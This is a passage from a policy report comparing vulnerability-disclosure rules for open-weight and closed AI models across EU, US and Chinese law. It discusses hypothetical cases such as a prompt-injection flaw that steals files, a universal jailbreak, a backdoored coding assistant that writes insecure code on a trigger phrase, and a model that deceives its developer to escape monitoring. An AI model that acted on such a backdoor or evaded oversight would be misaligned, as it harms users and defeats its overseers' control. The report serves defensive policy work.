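The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the European Commission (2025) drafted separate guidance for it. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, so this duty will have little practical effect before December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built by the developer of the underlying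 model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If such a system is high-risk, its maker must report incidents directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A company that builds on someone else's model will normally report to a national authority, whether it downloaded the weights or pays for access.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, demand access to it and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work much better on a closed model than on an open-weight one.

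### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability once they know that attackers are exploiting it. This duty also covers products they sold before that date and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products they no longer support.

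Suppose a company sells a desktop assistant built on GLM-5.3 and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are exploiting the imagined flaw that lets hidden text on a web page steal a user's files. Under the European Union's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), the company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must describe the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit, and what users can do. The final report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". That deadline might never arrive if only new weights counted as a measure, but advice to restrict what the assistant may do would probably count.

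The company reports through a single online platform, which passes the information to national incident response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the national team can delay sharing the information with other countries in exceptional circumstances. A manufacturer based outside the EU reports to the national team in the country where its representative, importer or distributor is located. If it has none of these, it reports to the team in the country where most of its European users are, but the developer of a downloaded model may not know which country that is.

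The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. For severe incidents, the law's recitals suggest publishing the information on a website or, if possible, contacting users directly. The European Commission's draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), would let manufacturers give details only to affected customers when publication might help attackers. A developer with no list of its users can't do this, so it has to publish the details or withhold them.

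If a researcher had found the same flaw before any attacker, nobody would have had to report it. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives the example of an unpatched vulnerability that ethical hackers submit to a bug bounty program. The manufacturer may report it voluntarily, but is required to only if there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack.

Jailbreaks mostly fall outside the reporting duty, even when criminals use them. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used "in a system without permission of the system owner", and someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer owns the system. The Act therefore covers flaws that let third parties attack a system but leaves out most flaws that let users misuse a model.

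The EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats downloaded software more strictly than hosted software. An app installed on a phone is a covered product, but a program that people only access remotely is not, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A closed model that people use only through a website is therefore generally outside the Act. If they use it through an installed app, the developer's remote processing can count as part of the app.

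A file of weights may not count as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as computer code, which the Commission's draft guidance says generally means instructions that a processor executes or statements in a programming language. Weights are neither, since they are numbers that other code reads. On this interpretation, the program that loads GLM-5.3 is software but the weights alone are not. However, developers usually publish weights together with code, and a regulator might treat the whole release as one product. The Commission adopted its final guidance on July 27, 2026, but may issue more on how the Act fits with the AI Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

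Even if the release counts as software, its developer may not be a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is generally outside the Act unless its maker charges for it or uses it to make money from other services. Z.AI gives away the weights of GLM-5.3 and sells access to its own hosted copy. A regulator could see the free weights as a way to attract paying customers, which might make Z.AI a manufacturer. Alternatively, Z.AI might have only the duties of an "open-source software steward" for the free weights. Orrick explains that this is the rule for the free version when a company offers free and paid versions of the same open-source software.

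Stewards are organisations that support open-source software for commercial use without selling it. Under the text reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, they must have a policy for handling vulnerabilities, but they must report exploited ones only to the extent that they help develop the software. They have to notify users only of severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for development, and they can't be fined. It is unclear whether stewards already have to report, because the article containing their duties formally applies from December 11, 2027, but ENISA presents its platform as serving them too. A private person who publishes free software has none of these duties.

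Companies that adapt a model may have more duties under this Act than under the AI Act. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, argues that anyone who builds an AI model into a product and sells it under their own name is its manufacturer. It also considers fine-tuning a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which would make whoever did it a manufacturer too. A company could therefore sell a lightly fine-tuned model, stay far below the AI Act's one-third threshold, and still have to report an attack within 24 hours. If it didn't, it could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover.

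From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will also need a contact point for vulnerability reports and a coordinated disclosure policy. They must tell the maintainer of a component about any vulnerability they find in it, even one that nobody has exploited, and share any fix they write. If weights count as a component, a deployer that discovers a flaw in GLM-5.3 will have to tell Z.AI. But the draft guidance exempts manufacturers that have made their own copy of an open-source component and no longer rely on the original maintainer for fixes. A company that fine-tunes its copy and ignores later releases might qualify.

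### The United States

No U.S. federal law generally requires developers to report flaws in AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report these incidents.

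Developers must report three kinds of critical safety incident that involve actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with the weights, deaths or injuries after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report when a model deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary jailbreak fits none of these descriptions, because the user, not the model, gets past the controls.

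SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but a developer is unlikely to discover that a downloaded copy is deceiving anyone.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. It too is mainly about incidents and makes no general exception for open-weight models.

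Federal policy has relied more on voluntary cooperation. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the risks grew. This advice imposed no reporting duty on developers.

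President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the Treasury leads it and that companies join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings and helps distribute patches. It is therefore designed for flaws that AI finds in other software, which somebody can usually fix, not flaws in the models themselves.

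The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). ExecutiveGov notes that the framework doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The government has still restricted closed models, including through the export-control order on Fable 5. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to.

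The same newsletter reported in late June that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations and had moved the work into a classified framework. This cannot have been a complete and lasting ban, because CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23. Pompilio's summary of the order doesn't mention such an instruction either. The instruction may have been narrower or temporary. Whether CAISI can publish matters for open-weight models because a public evaluation can warn deployers about flaws that the developer hasn't disclosed.

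Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
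- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

Evaluators inside a company could learn of a flaw before it harmed anyone, and perhaps before the company published the model's weights.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs warned that American companies would need years to remove the models later, and wanted the country to build up its own open models. Their recommendation depends on a model's origin as well as its openness. It would expose fewer American organisations to a flaw in GLM-5.3, but those still using the model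 would need someone to tell them about the flaw.

### China

China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products require much more than the American and European laws. A provider of hardware or software must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The provider must also fix the flaw promptly and tell users who may be affected how to protect themselves. The government therefore learns about flaws before they are fixed, and could use that information to warn people or to attack them.

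The rules also generally bar people who find a vulnerability from publishing it before the provider offers a fix. If they think they need to publish earlier, they must assess this with the provider and report to the authorities. They may not publish tools made to exploit it, or details of flaws in systems that a network operator is using. They also may not give unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider.

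The rules don't distinguish open from closed models, and it is unclear how far they apply to weights or jailbreaks. If they apply to weights, they fit badly. They set no date when a finder may simply publish a flaw that nobody can fix. A researcher in China who found the file-stealing flaw in GLM-5.3 could tell Z.AI, but could not privately warn Hugging Face or an American host. The restriction does less harm for a closed model, because the developer is usually the one that can act. The same researcher could report a flaw in Fable 5 directly to Anthropic, because Anthropic is its provider.

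China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from 2026, is official guidance, not a regulation, so it can encourage developers to manage and report risks but doesn't by itself create a legal duty.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. ChinaTechNews reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment late that month. Depending on the final definitions, the controls could affect open-weight models more, because publishing weights makes them available abroad immediately, whereas a hosted service can block foreign users or remove a feature. The controls might also affect a researcher who sends a foreign developer a tool that demonstrates an attack.

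### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a hosted model means using someone else's computers. In the United States, a researcher who goes beyond what the operator allows may face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a lawsuit for breach of contract, or the loss of an account. The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research, but an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't bind courts, private litigants or the states.

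The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, which makes the limits of permitted testing more important. The order does not necessarily threaten a researcher who only prompts a model. A researcher who uses a jailbroken model to test an attack on a real company's server is in a much weaker legal position unless the server's owner has agreed, wherever the model's weights are stored.

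Someone who tests downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't access anyone else's system, so computer-misuse law is much less of a concern, though the licence still applies. Testing an open-weight model through a hosted service carries most of the legal risks of testing a closed one.

Copyright law can also create legal risk for security researchers. American law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, with exemptions that the Copyright Office reviews every three years. According to *Policy Pulse*, the office refused an exemption for AI security research in 2024 and opened its next review in June 2026. There is therefore still no exemption specifically for AI security researchers, who might break this law by getting around a hosted model's controls. Openly published weights usually have no such controls.

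Britain offers researchers even less legal protection. Campaigners there want a legal defence for security work that would otherwise break the Computer Misuse Act. *Policy Pulse* reports that the government's draft defence would protect only about 300 of 69,600 security professionals, because it is limited to British nationals with a particular professional title. It also covers only scanning, so it wouldn't help an independent researcher who jailbreaks a hosted model.

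The EU's code of practice has a more useful safe harbour, though only for signatories' models that pose systemic risk. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless publishing would materially increase systemic risk. That limit is much stricter on developers than the open-ended confidentiality of the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties. It is the same for open and closed models, although a developer can also meet its duty to give evaluators access by publishing the weights.

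The Cyber Resilience Act will add a narrower protection, under which voluntarily reporting a vulnerability to the authorities won't by itself increase the reporter's liability. The protection won't excuse any offence the reporter committed while finding the flaw.

### How the reporting duties compare

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who must report what | To whom and how fast | Flaws that have harmed nobody | Effect of open release |
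|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; in force | Developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Usually not, but signatories may have to update their risk report | No exemption at systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; obligations postponed | Makers of the systems report serious incidents | National authority or AI Office; usually within 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases | No | Makes little difference |
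| EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers; reporting in force | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | National response team and ENISA; 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Voluntary; from December 2027, flaws in components go to their maintainers | Free open-source software is often exempt; unclear for weights |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, stewards; start date unclear | Exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, and some severe incidents | Same recipients and deadlines | Voluntary | This lighter category exists only for open-source software |
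| California SB 53; in force | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only certain kinds of deception by a model | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act; applies from January 1, 2027 | Developers of the largest models report safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Mostly not | No general exemption |
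| US executive order of June 2026; in force | Nobody; companies may share software vulnerabilities | Clearinghouse, no mandatory deadline | Voluntary | No separate rule |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules; in force | Providers report vulnerabilities in their network products | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, two days | Yes | No separate rule; unclear for weights |

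## Should the disclosure rules differ, and on what basis?

Some proposals for treating open-weight models differently concern what developers must do, and others concern what finders may publish. There are five main positions:

- one rule for all models;
- lighter duties for open developers than for closed ones;
- heavier duties for open developers before they release the weights;
- more restraint by people who publish flaws in open-weight models;
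- less restraint by those people, because there is no fix to wait for.

Some of these are compatible. A government could require more testing before release, for example, while finders published less afterwards.

### One rule for every model

A single rule would be the easiest to follow because people who find a flaw often don't know how many models it affects. Longpre's 2025 proposal for a shared reporting system was partly meant to solve this problem. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre complained that people share some jailbreaks with only one company even though they might affect many. Under a single rule, the finder could send every affected developer the same report on the same terms, and no developer could get easier terms by changing how it releases its model.

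Besides Longpre's group, Barton-Cooper and Gleave come close to this position, since their clearinghouse would notify all affected developers at once under the same limited embargo. A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, also comes close. It requires every organisation that develops or operates an AI system to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. The standard isn't binding by itself, but HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes, expects regulators and buyers to adopt it.

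These proposals make a good case for giving every developer the same duty to receive reports. A common date for publishing the details is harder to defend, because nobody can push a fix to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whatever the deadline.

The best theoretical support for treating open and closed models alike comes from work on software. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that opening a system helps attackers find vulnerabilities faster but helps defenders just as much.

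Anderson starts from the observation that testers find the most obvious bugs first and take longer to find each further bug. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was initially. If K is 1, software that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once in the next 10,000 hours.

Now suppose the maker hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Testing for t hours then finds only as many bugs as t/λ hours would with the code, so more bugs remain. Someone with the code would then find failures at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ) = λK/t. Attackers without the code search λ times more slowly, so their rate is λK/t ÷ λ = K/t, the same as for open software. If λ is 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the code are equivalent to 2,000 with it. An attacker would then need about 2,000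 hours to find a failure with the code and about 10,000 without it.

Anderson claimed this only for an ideal world where there are many independent bugs, people discover them at random, and somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found.

The last assumption fails completely for misuse flaws in downloaded weights. Suppose a developer tests a model for 1,000 hours before release and outsiders test it for another 99,000 hours after. If every repair reached every copy, the failure rate would fall from one in 1,000 hours to one in 100,000. In a copy that a misuser keeps unchanged, the rate stays at one in 1,000, and the misuser can also read about any flaws the outsiders publish. Openness still helps attackers find flaws, but the defenders' work no longer offsets this.

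In a third-party attack, the victim's copy of the model matters more than the attacker's. An attacker can develop a prompt injection on an old copy of GLM-5.3, but the injection has to work on the agent a company is running today. If the company has installed repaired weights, the old copy is of little use to the attacker. Anderson's symmetry therefore breaks only to the extent that companies fail to update.

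The other assumptions hold only partly. Jailbreaks are not independent, because one that works often suggests others. Anderson describes a similar problem with the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. Outsiders had mostly ignored these devices for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Related bugs can also help defenders, who may learn to prevent a whole class of them. Attackers also don't search at random, since anyone with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are promising. Zingg and colleagues think that finding a flaw in a language model now depends mainly on how much computing power someone will pay for, and that attackers may have more reason to pay.

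There are many possible jailbreaks, so defenders are unlikely to find the one an attacker uses. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they include the attacker's is only about one in 1,000. The developer of a closed model has the same problem, but it can add a classifier that blocks dangerous answers without knowing every prompt that might produce them.

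Anderson also discusses Eric Rescorla's argument that fixing and disclosing independent vulnerabilities may do more harm than good, because each repair leaves patched software almost as easy to attack as before, while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. Nearly all the copies of an open-weight model that people misuse are unpatched.

Anderson's argument therefore supports the same disclosure rules for open and closed systems when fixes reach the copies that attackers need to exploit. The argument fits ordinary software fairly well, and Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open-source and closed-source programs. But it doesn't support publishing jailbreaks of open-weight and closed-weight models on the same schedule.

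### Lighter or heavier duties for open developers

The argument for lighter duties on open-weight developers is that openness already achieves part of what disclosure is for. Outsiders can test the model without anyone's permission, publish what they find and repair their own copies. Open-weight developers may also earn nothing from most of their users and have no way to contact them. European law already exempts some open-source developers from certain duties, partly to encourage open-source releases. Tse and colleagues accept simplified evaluation and self-governance for open-weight models well below the frontier, though this leniency has more to do with the models' limited capabilities than with their openness.

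Zingg and colleagues warn that exemptions for open models may leave them with less scrutiny. They also show that even if a developer publishes the weights, the data and the training code, users can't check that the data and code produced those weights, because repeating the training is very expensive and would give slightly different weights anyway. Users of an open-weight model therefore still depend partly on what the developer tells them. It would be unreasonable to require Z.AI to email everyone who has a copy of GLM-5.3, but providing a security contact and a public list of known flaws would take little effort.

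Supporters of heavier duties point out that the period before release is the developer's last chance to put a fix into every copy. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They note that OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it to perform malicious tasks before deciding to release it, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

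Tse and colleagues agree that thresholds should be stricter for open-weight models, which is notable because Z.AI co-wrote their framework and publishes such models itself. They argue that the same capability is more dangerous once the weights are public, because more people can alter the model and nobody can monitor them. They would adjust the duties to the model's ability:

- A release that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.
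- A release that matches them would need standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- A release well below them would need only the lighter measures.

This would spare most small developers, but whenever a closed developer releases a more capable model, an open-weight model of fixed ability moves closer to the lighter category, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The framework acknowledges that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases and recommends reviewing the thresholds periodically.

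Both proposals are mainly about whether to release a model, but they could include disclosure rules. A developer might have to invite outside reports, fix the severe flaws while it still controls the weights, and publish a list of those that remain.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that restricting open-weight models may move the risk elsewhere. People who lose access may turn to foreign providers or informal channels where nobody can audit what they do. Poorer countries that can't train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign services. As evidence, Gomes cites the smuggling of restricted AI chips and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is a reasonable warning about bans, but it applies less to testing, because a developer that spends another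 month fixing flaws only delays access.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises a different objection, that open models give defenders a way to keep up with attackers. In an earlier post, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. After "Black October", a wave of critical software vulnerabilities, Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

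One of Lambert's examples supports both sides. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. Defenders can use the same model to find such browser flaws first, but attackers can use it too, though they would still have to lure people to the site. The example is a good reason not to assume that every delay in releasing weights makes people safer, but a much weaker reason to release a model with known flaws that the developer could have fixed.

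### Should finders hold back more or less?

The case for more restraint with open-weight models is that attackers can use a published jailbreak for as long as they keep their copies of the model. The earlier numerical example suggests that withholding the jailbreak can prevent a lot of harm if attackers wouldn't soon find it themselves, but almost none if they would.

The same fact also supports the case for less restraint. If nobody can fix the copies in circulation, an embargo delays a useful warning and lets the developer avoid criticism. Failure First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* argues more generally for publishing jailbreaks on the grounds that "the attackers already know", and points out that several well-known techniques have been public for years. It also accepts that attackers can use each technique it documents for defenders. Its argument is convincing for old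 techniques but not for a new one that took an expert months to develop.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator in San Francisco, already addresses open weights in its disclosure rules, which combine parts of both positions. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) divides flaws into two categories.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- People widely agree that it is undesirable.
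- Malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category includes ordinary security bugs and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with biological or cyber attacks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

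Transluce classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, extremism and harm to users' mental health. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For instance, publishing might help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

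An exception allows Transluce to withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details of chemical and biological weapons. The policy says this concern applies especially to "open weight models or other systems where such flaws could not feasibly be patched".

Under this policy, the lack of a fix thus weakens the reason to give the developer advance notice of a behavioural flaw, but strengthens the reason to keep dangerous details out of the public report. Because the timing of a report is separate from its level of detail, Transluce could announce quickly that a model's safeguards fail without revealing the prompt that defeats them.

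The policy is less clear about a universal jailbreak of an open-weight model. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition requires a feasible fix. A filter on the developer's own service might count as a fix, even though it wouldn't protect downloaded copies. If it doesn't count, the jailbreak might fall into the behavioural category, where Transluce makes no general promise of advance notice. Transluce could settle this by saying it will give the developer and the main hosts advance notice whenever they can protect a substantial number of users.

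Another exception could affect open-weight models disproportionately. Transluce may give no advance notice to developers without a reasonable disclosure policy that offers researchers a safe harbour. That gives developers a good reason to write one. But if a small developer of an open-weight model has no policy, the companies using its model may miss out on an early repair through no fault of their own.

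Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event it hosted. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in their independent evaluations. On this description, each evaluator would choose its own deadline and how to treat open weights, so two evaluators could comply and still publish the same jailbreak on different terms.

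SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems, has a rule closer to traditional software disclosure. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, the company publishes its vulnerability report on day 90, or as soon as the vendor releases a patch. It may give the vendor more time if the two are communicating well and the vendor is actively working on a fix. This works well for a closed service, but publishing a full jailbreak on the day new weights came out would help people misuse old weights they had kept.

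Evaluators can also lose control over the decision. Transluce's policy allows for confidentiality agreements that prevent it from following its own rules, although Transluce promises to follow their spirit as far as it can. A developer that grants special access may therefore be able to negotiate more secrecy than the public policy suggests.

### A rule based on who can fix the flaw

Transluce mentions open weights as an example of systems that nobody can feasibly patch. A more general rule could drop the distinction between open and closed models and depend on two questions: can someone deliver a fix, and do the people who hold the copies want it? It might work as follows:

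- If a developer or host can fix every relevant copy, the finder tells it privately, waits for the fix or a fixed deadline, and then publishes.
- If users want a fix but have to apply it themselves, the finder also tells the main hosts and deployers. The finder publishes a warning as soon as users can protect themselves, and holds back the method until they have had time to do so.
- If some holders want to exploit the flaw and nobody can make them accept a fix, the finder tells the affected developers and hosts, and governments if the danger is severe. The finder may publish how serious the flaw is, but withholds the method for as long as it would still give attackers a substantial advantage.

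Whether a model's weights are open is often a good guide to which disclosure rules should apply, but not always. The developer of a closed-weight model can't fix stolen copies of the weights, and a few hosting companies may be able to protect most users of a very large open-weight model.

Fine-tuning services are another example. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights misses part of the problem, since anyone who can fine-tune a closed model can exploit the same weakness. A rule based on fixability would account for both this shared weakness and OpenAI's ability to act on a report about its own service.

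The main difficulty is deciding whether a flaw can be fixed. A developer can save money by claiming that it can't, and Google and its critics already disagree about whether blocking jailbreaks takes years of research or only a few examples. Anderson recalls giving a vendor time before publication, but its departments spent all of it arguing over which of them was to blame. A finder could therefore assume that a developer can act unless it explains why it can't, and ask an independent expert to check the explanation. Even if the explanation is sound, the developer should still lose something by giving it, because the finder could tell customers that the model has a serious weakness the developer doesn't expect to fix.

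The answer may also change if a host adds a filter or attackers discover the method, since withholding it would then achieve little. So the finder should set a date to reconsider.

Finders may consider all this too complicated, since checking whether a model's weights are public is much easier than investigating who can repair the model. They could instead base their starting assumptions on whether the weights are public. If they are, the finder would assume that nobody can fix a misuse flaw in the downloaded copies, but that users will want to fix a third-party attack flaw. The finder could revise either assumption given better information.

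### Three cases

The positions are easier to compare on particular flaws. Suppose a finder discovers three:

- a bug that lets a stranger take over a server running a model, like the PyTorch flaw in 2025;
- a universal jailbreak of an open-weight model that gives detailed help with biological weapons;
- a backdoor in an open-weight coding assistant that makes it write insecure programs when it sees a certain phrase.

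In the table, "one rule" means telling the developer or maintainer and publishing full details after a fix or a deadline.

| Position | Bug in serving software | Universal jailbreak | Backdoor in downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | Works well, because users want the patch | The finder eventually publishes the method while old copies remain vulnerable | The developer hears first, though it may be the culprit, and users hear late |
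| Lighter duties for open developers | Users may not get a warning if the exemption covers the software too | The developer may leave even its own service and next model unrepaired | Users may not get the warning they need |
| Heavier duties before release | Little help if the bug is in somebody else's software | Testers may find the jailbreak while the developer can still train against it | Testers may catch an outsider's backdoor, but a dishonest developer can hide its own |
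| More restraint by finders | Needless delay once there is a patch | Keeps the method from people who couldn't have found it | Harmful if it delays the warning to users |
| Less restraint by finders | Exposes servers before there is a patch | Gives the method to everyone who has a copy | Lets users switch models at once, but may reveal the phrase to attackers |
| Rule based on fixability | Ordinary deadline | Private reports to developers and hosts, with the method withheld | Fast public warning, with the phrase withheld |

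In the first case, there is no reason to treat open and closed models differently, because the maintainers can write a patch and everyone who runs the software wants it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is a suitable template, since it combines a short deadline with reports that a human has reviewed and, where possible, a suggested fix. Exempting open models would make things worse if the exemption also covered the software that runs them.

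The universal jailbreak is the best case for more restraint. Under one rule with a 60-day deadline, the finder would publish on day 60 even if this only helped people misuse old copies. Under Transluce's exception, the finder could keep the method private. If the same prompt also worked on closed models, their developers would need time to block it. Even after they blocked it, publishing the method could still harm people because it would still work on the open copies. But the finder could tell the public that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was, and which developers had blocked it.

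Heavier duties before release could prevent some of this harm, but only if testers find the jailbreak and the developer can train the model to resist it. They can't help with jailbreaks discovered after release.

The backdoor needs nearly the opposite treatment. People who run the coding assistant can protect themselves by switching models before anyone has repaired it, so they need the name and hash of the affected weights as soon as possible. They don't need the phrase that activates the backdoor, and publishing it would let attackers use it against anyone who hadn't yet switched. Zingg and colleagues also describe theoretical work suggesting that software placed around a model could remove the effects of some backdoors without detecting them, which might eventually give users another option.

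A strict duty to tell the developer first could be dangerous for backdoors, because the developer may have planted them. Transluce's policy is flexible enough to avoid this, since Transluce says it will generally notify developers first, particularly when there is evidence that this reduces harm. A finder who suspects the developer could instead tell the model's main hosts and a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and publish as soon as the result is confirmed.

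The jailbreak and the backdoor are both flaws in open weights that the developer can't fix in existing copies. More restraint in disclosure is sensible for the jailbreak but harmful for the backdoor if it delays the warning. A rule based on openness alone would treat both flaws the same way, so it would be wrong for one of them.

### Side effects of separate rules

Heavier duties for open developers could encourage companies to keep their weights private, which would make their models harder for outsiders to study. This would also hurt research on closed models, because, as Zingg and colleagues note, much of what researchers know about flaws in closed models came from work on open ones. Pre-release duties would be less likely to encourage secrecy if similar duties applied to closed models of the same ability, with a stricter standard for open models only where it was justified because they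 cannot be fixed after release.

Demanding secrecy can also backfire. In 2003 Citibank sought an injunction to stop Anderson and two colleagues from disclosing vulnerabilities in cash machine systems. The researchers published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times. A rule that lets developers of open-weight models demand indefinite silence could push finders to publish before anyone can stop them.

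Small developers would struggle with some duties much more than with others. A student who releases a lightly altered model can publish an email address and name the original model, but can't pay for an outside audit or answer reports around the clock. Limiting the expensive duties to highly capable models would solve most of this problem. But as Gomes points out, people who remove a model's safeguards usually stay below the legal thresholds, so this limit would exempt most of them. Requiring them to report makes little sense because those who mean harm wouldn't comply, so platforms and hosts would have to look for the altered models.

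Separate rules might give closed developers new reasons to suppress reports. If finders withheld the details of every jailbreak that still worked on some open-weight model, a closed developer whose model had the same weakness could cite the open model and ask finders never to publish. Buyers would also get a distorted comparison if finders published flaws in open models immediately but waited for permission to publish flaws in closed ones.

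Fear of lawsuits may already give developers a reason to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but walked back its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. As long as developers can ignore reports without consequence, many will go unanswered whatever the disclosure rules are. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software which found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. A fixed date for publishing at least a flaw's existence and severity would make ignoring it riskier for the developer, even when the method of exploiting it has to stay secret.

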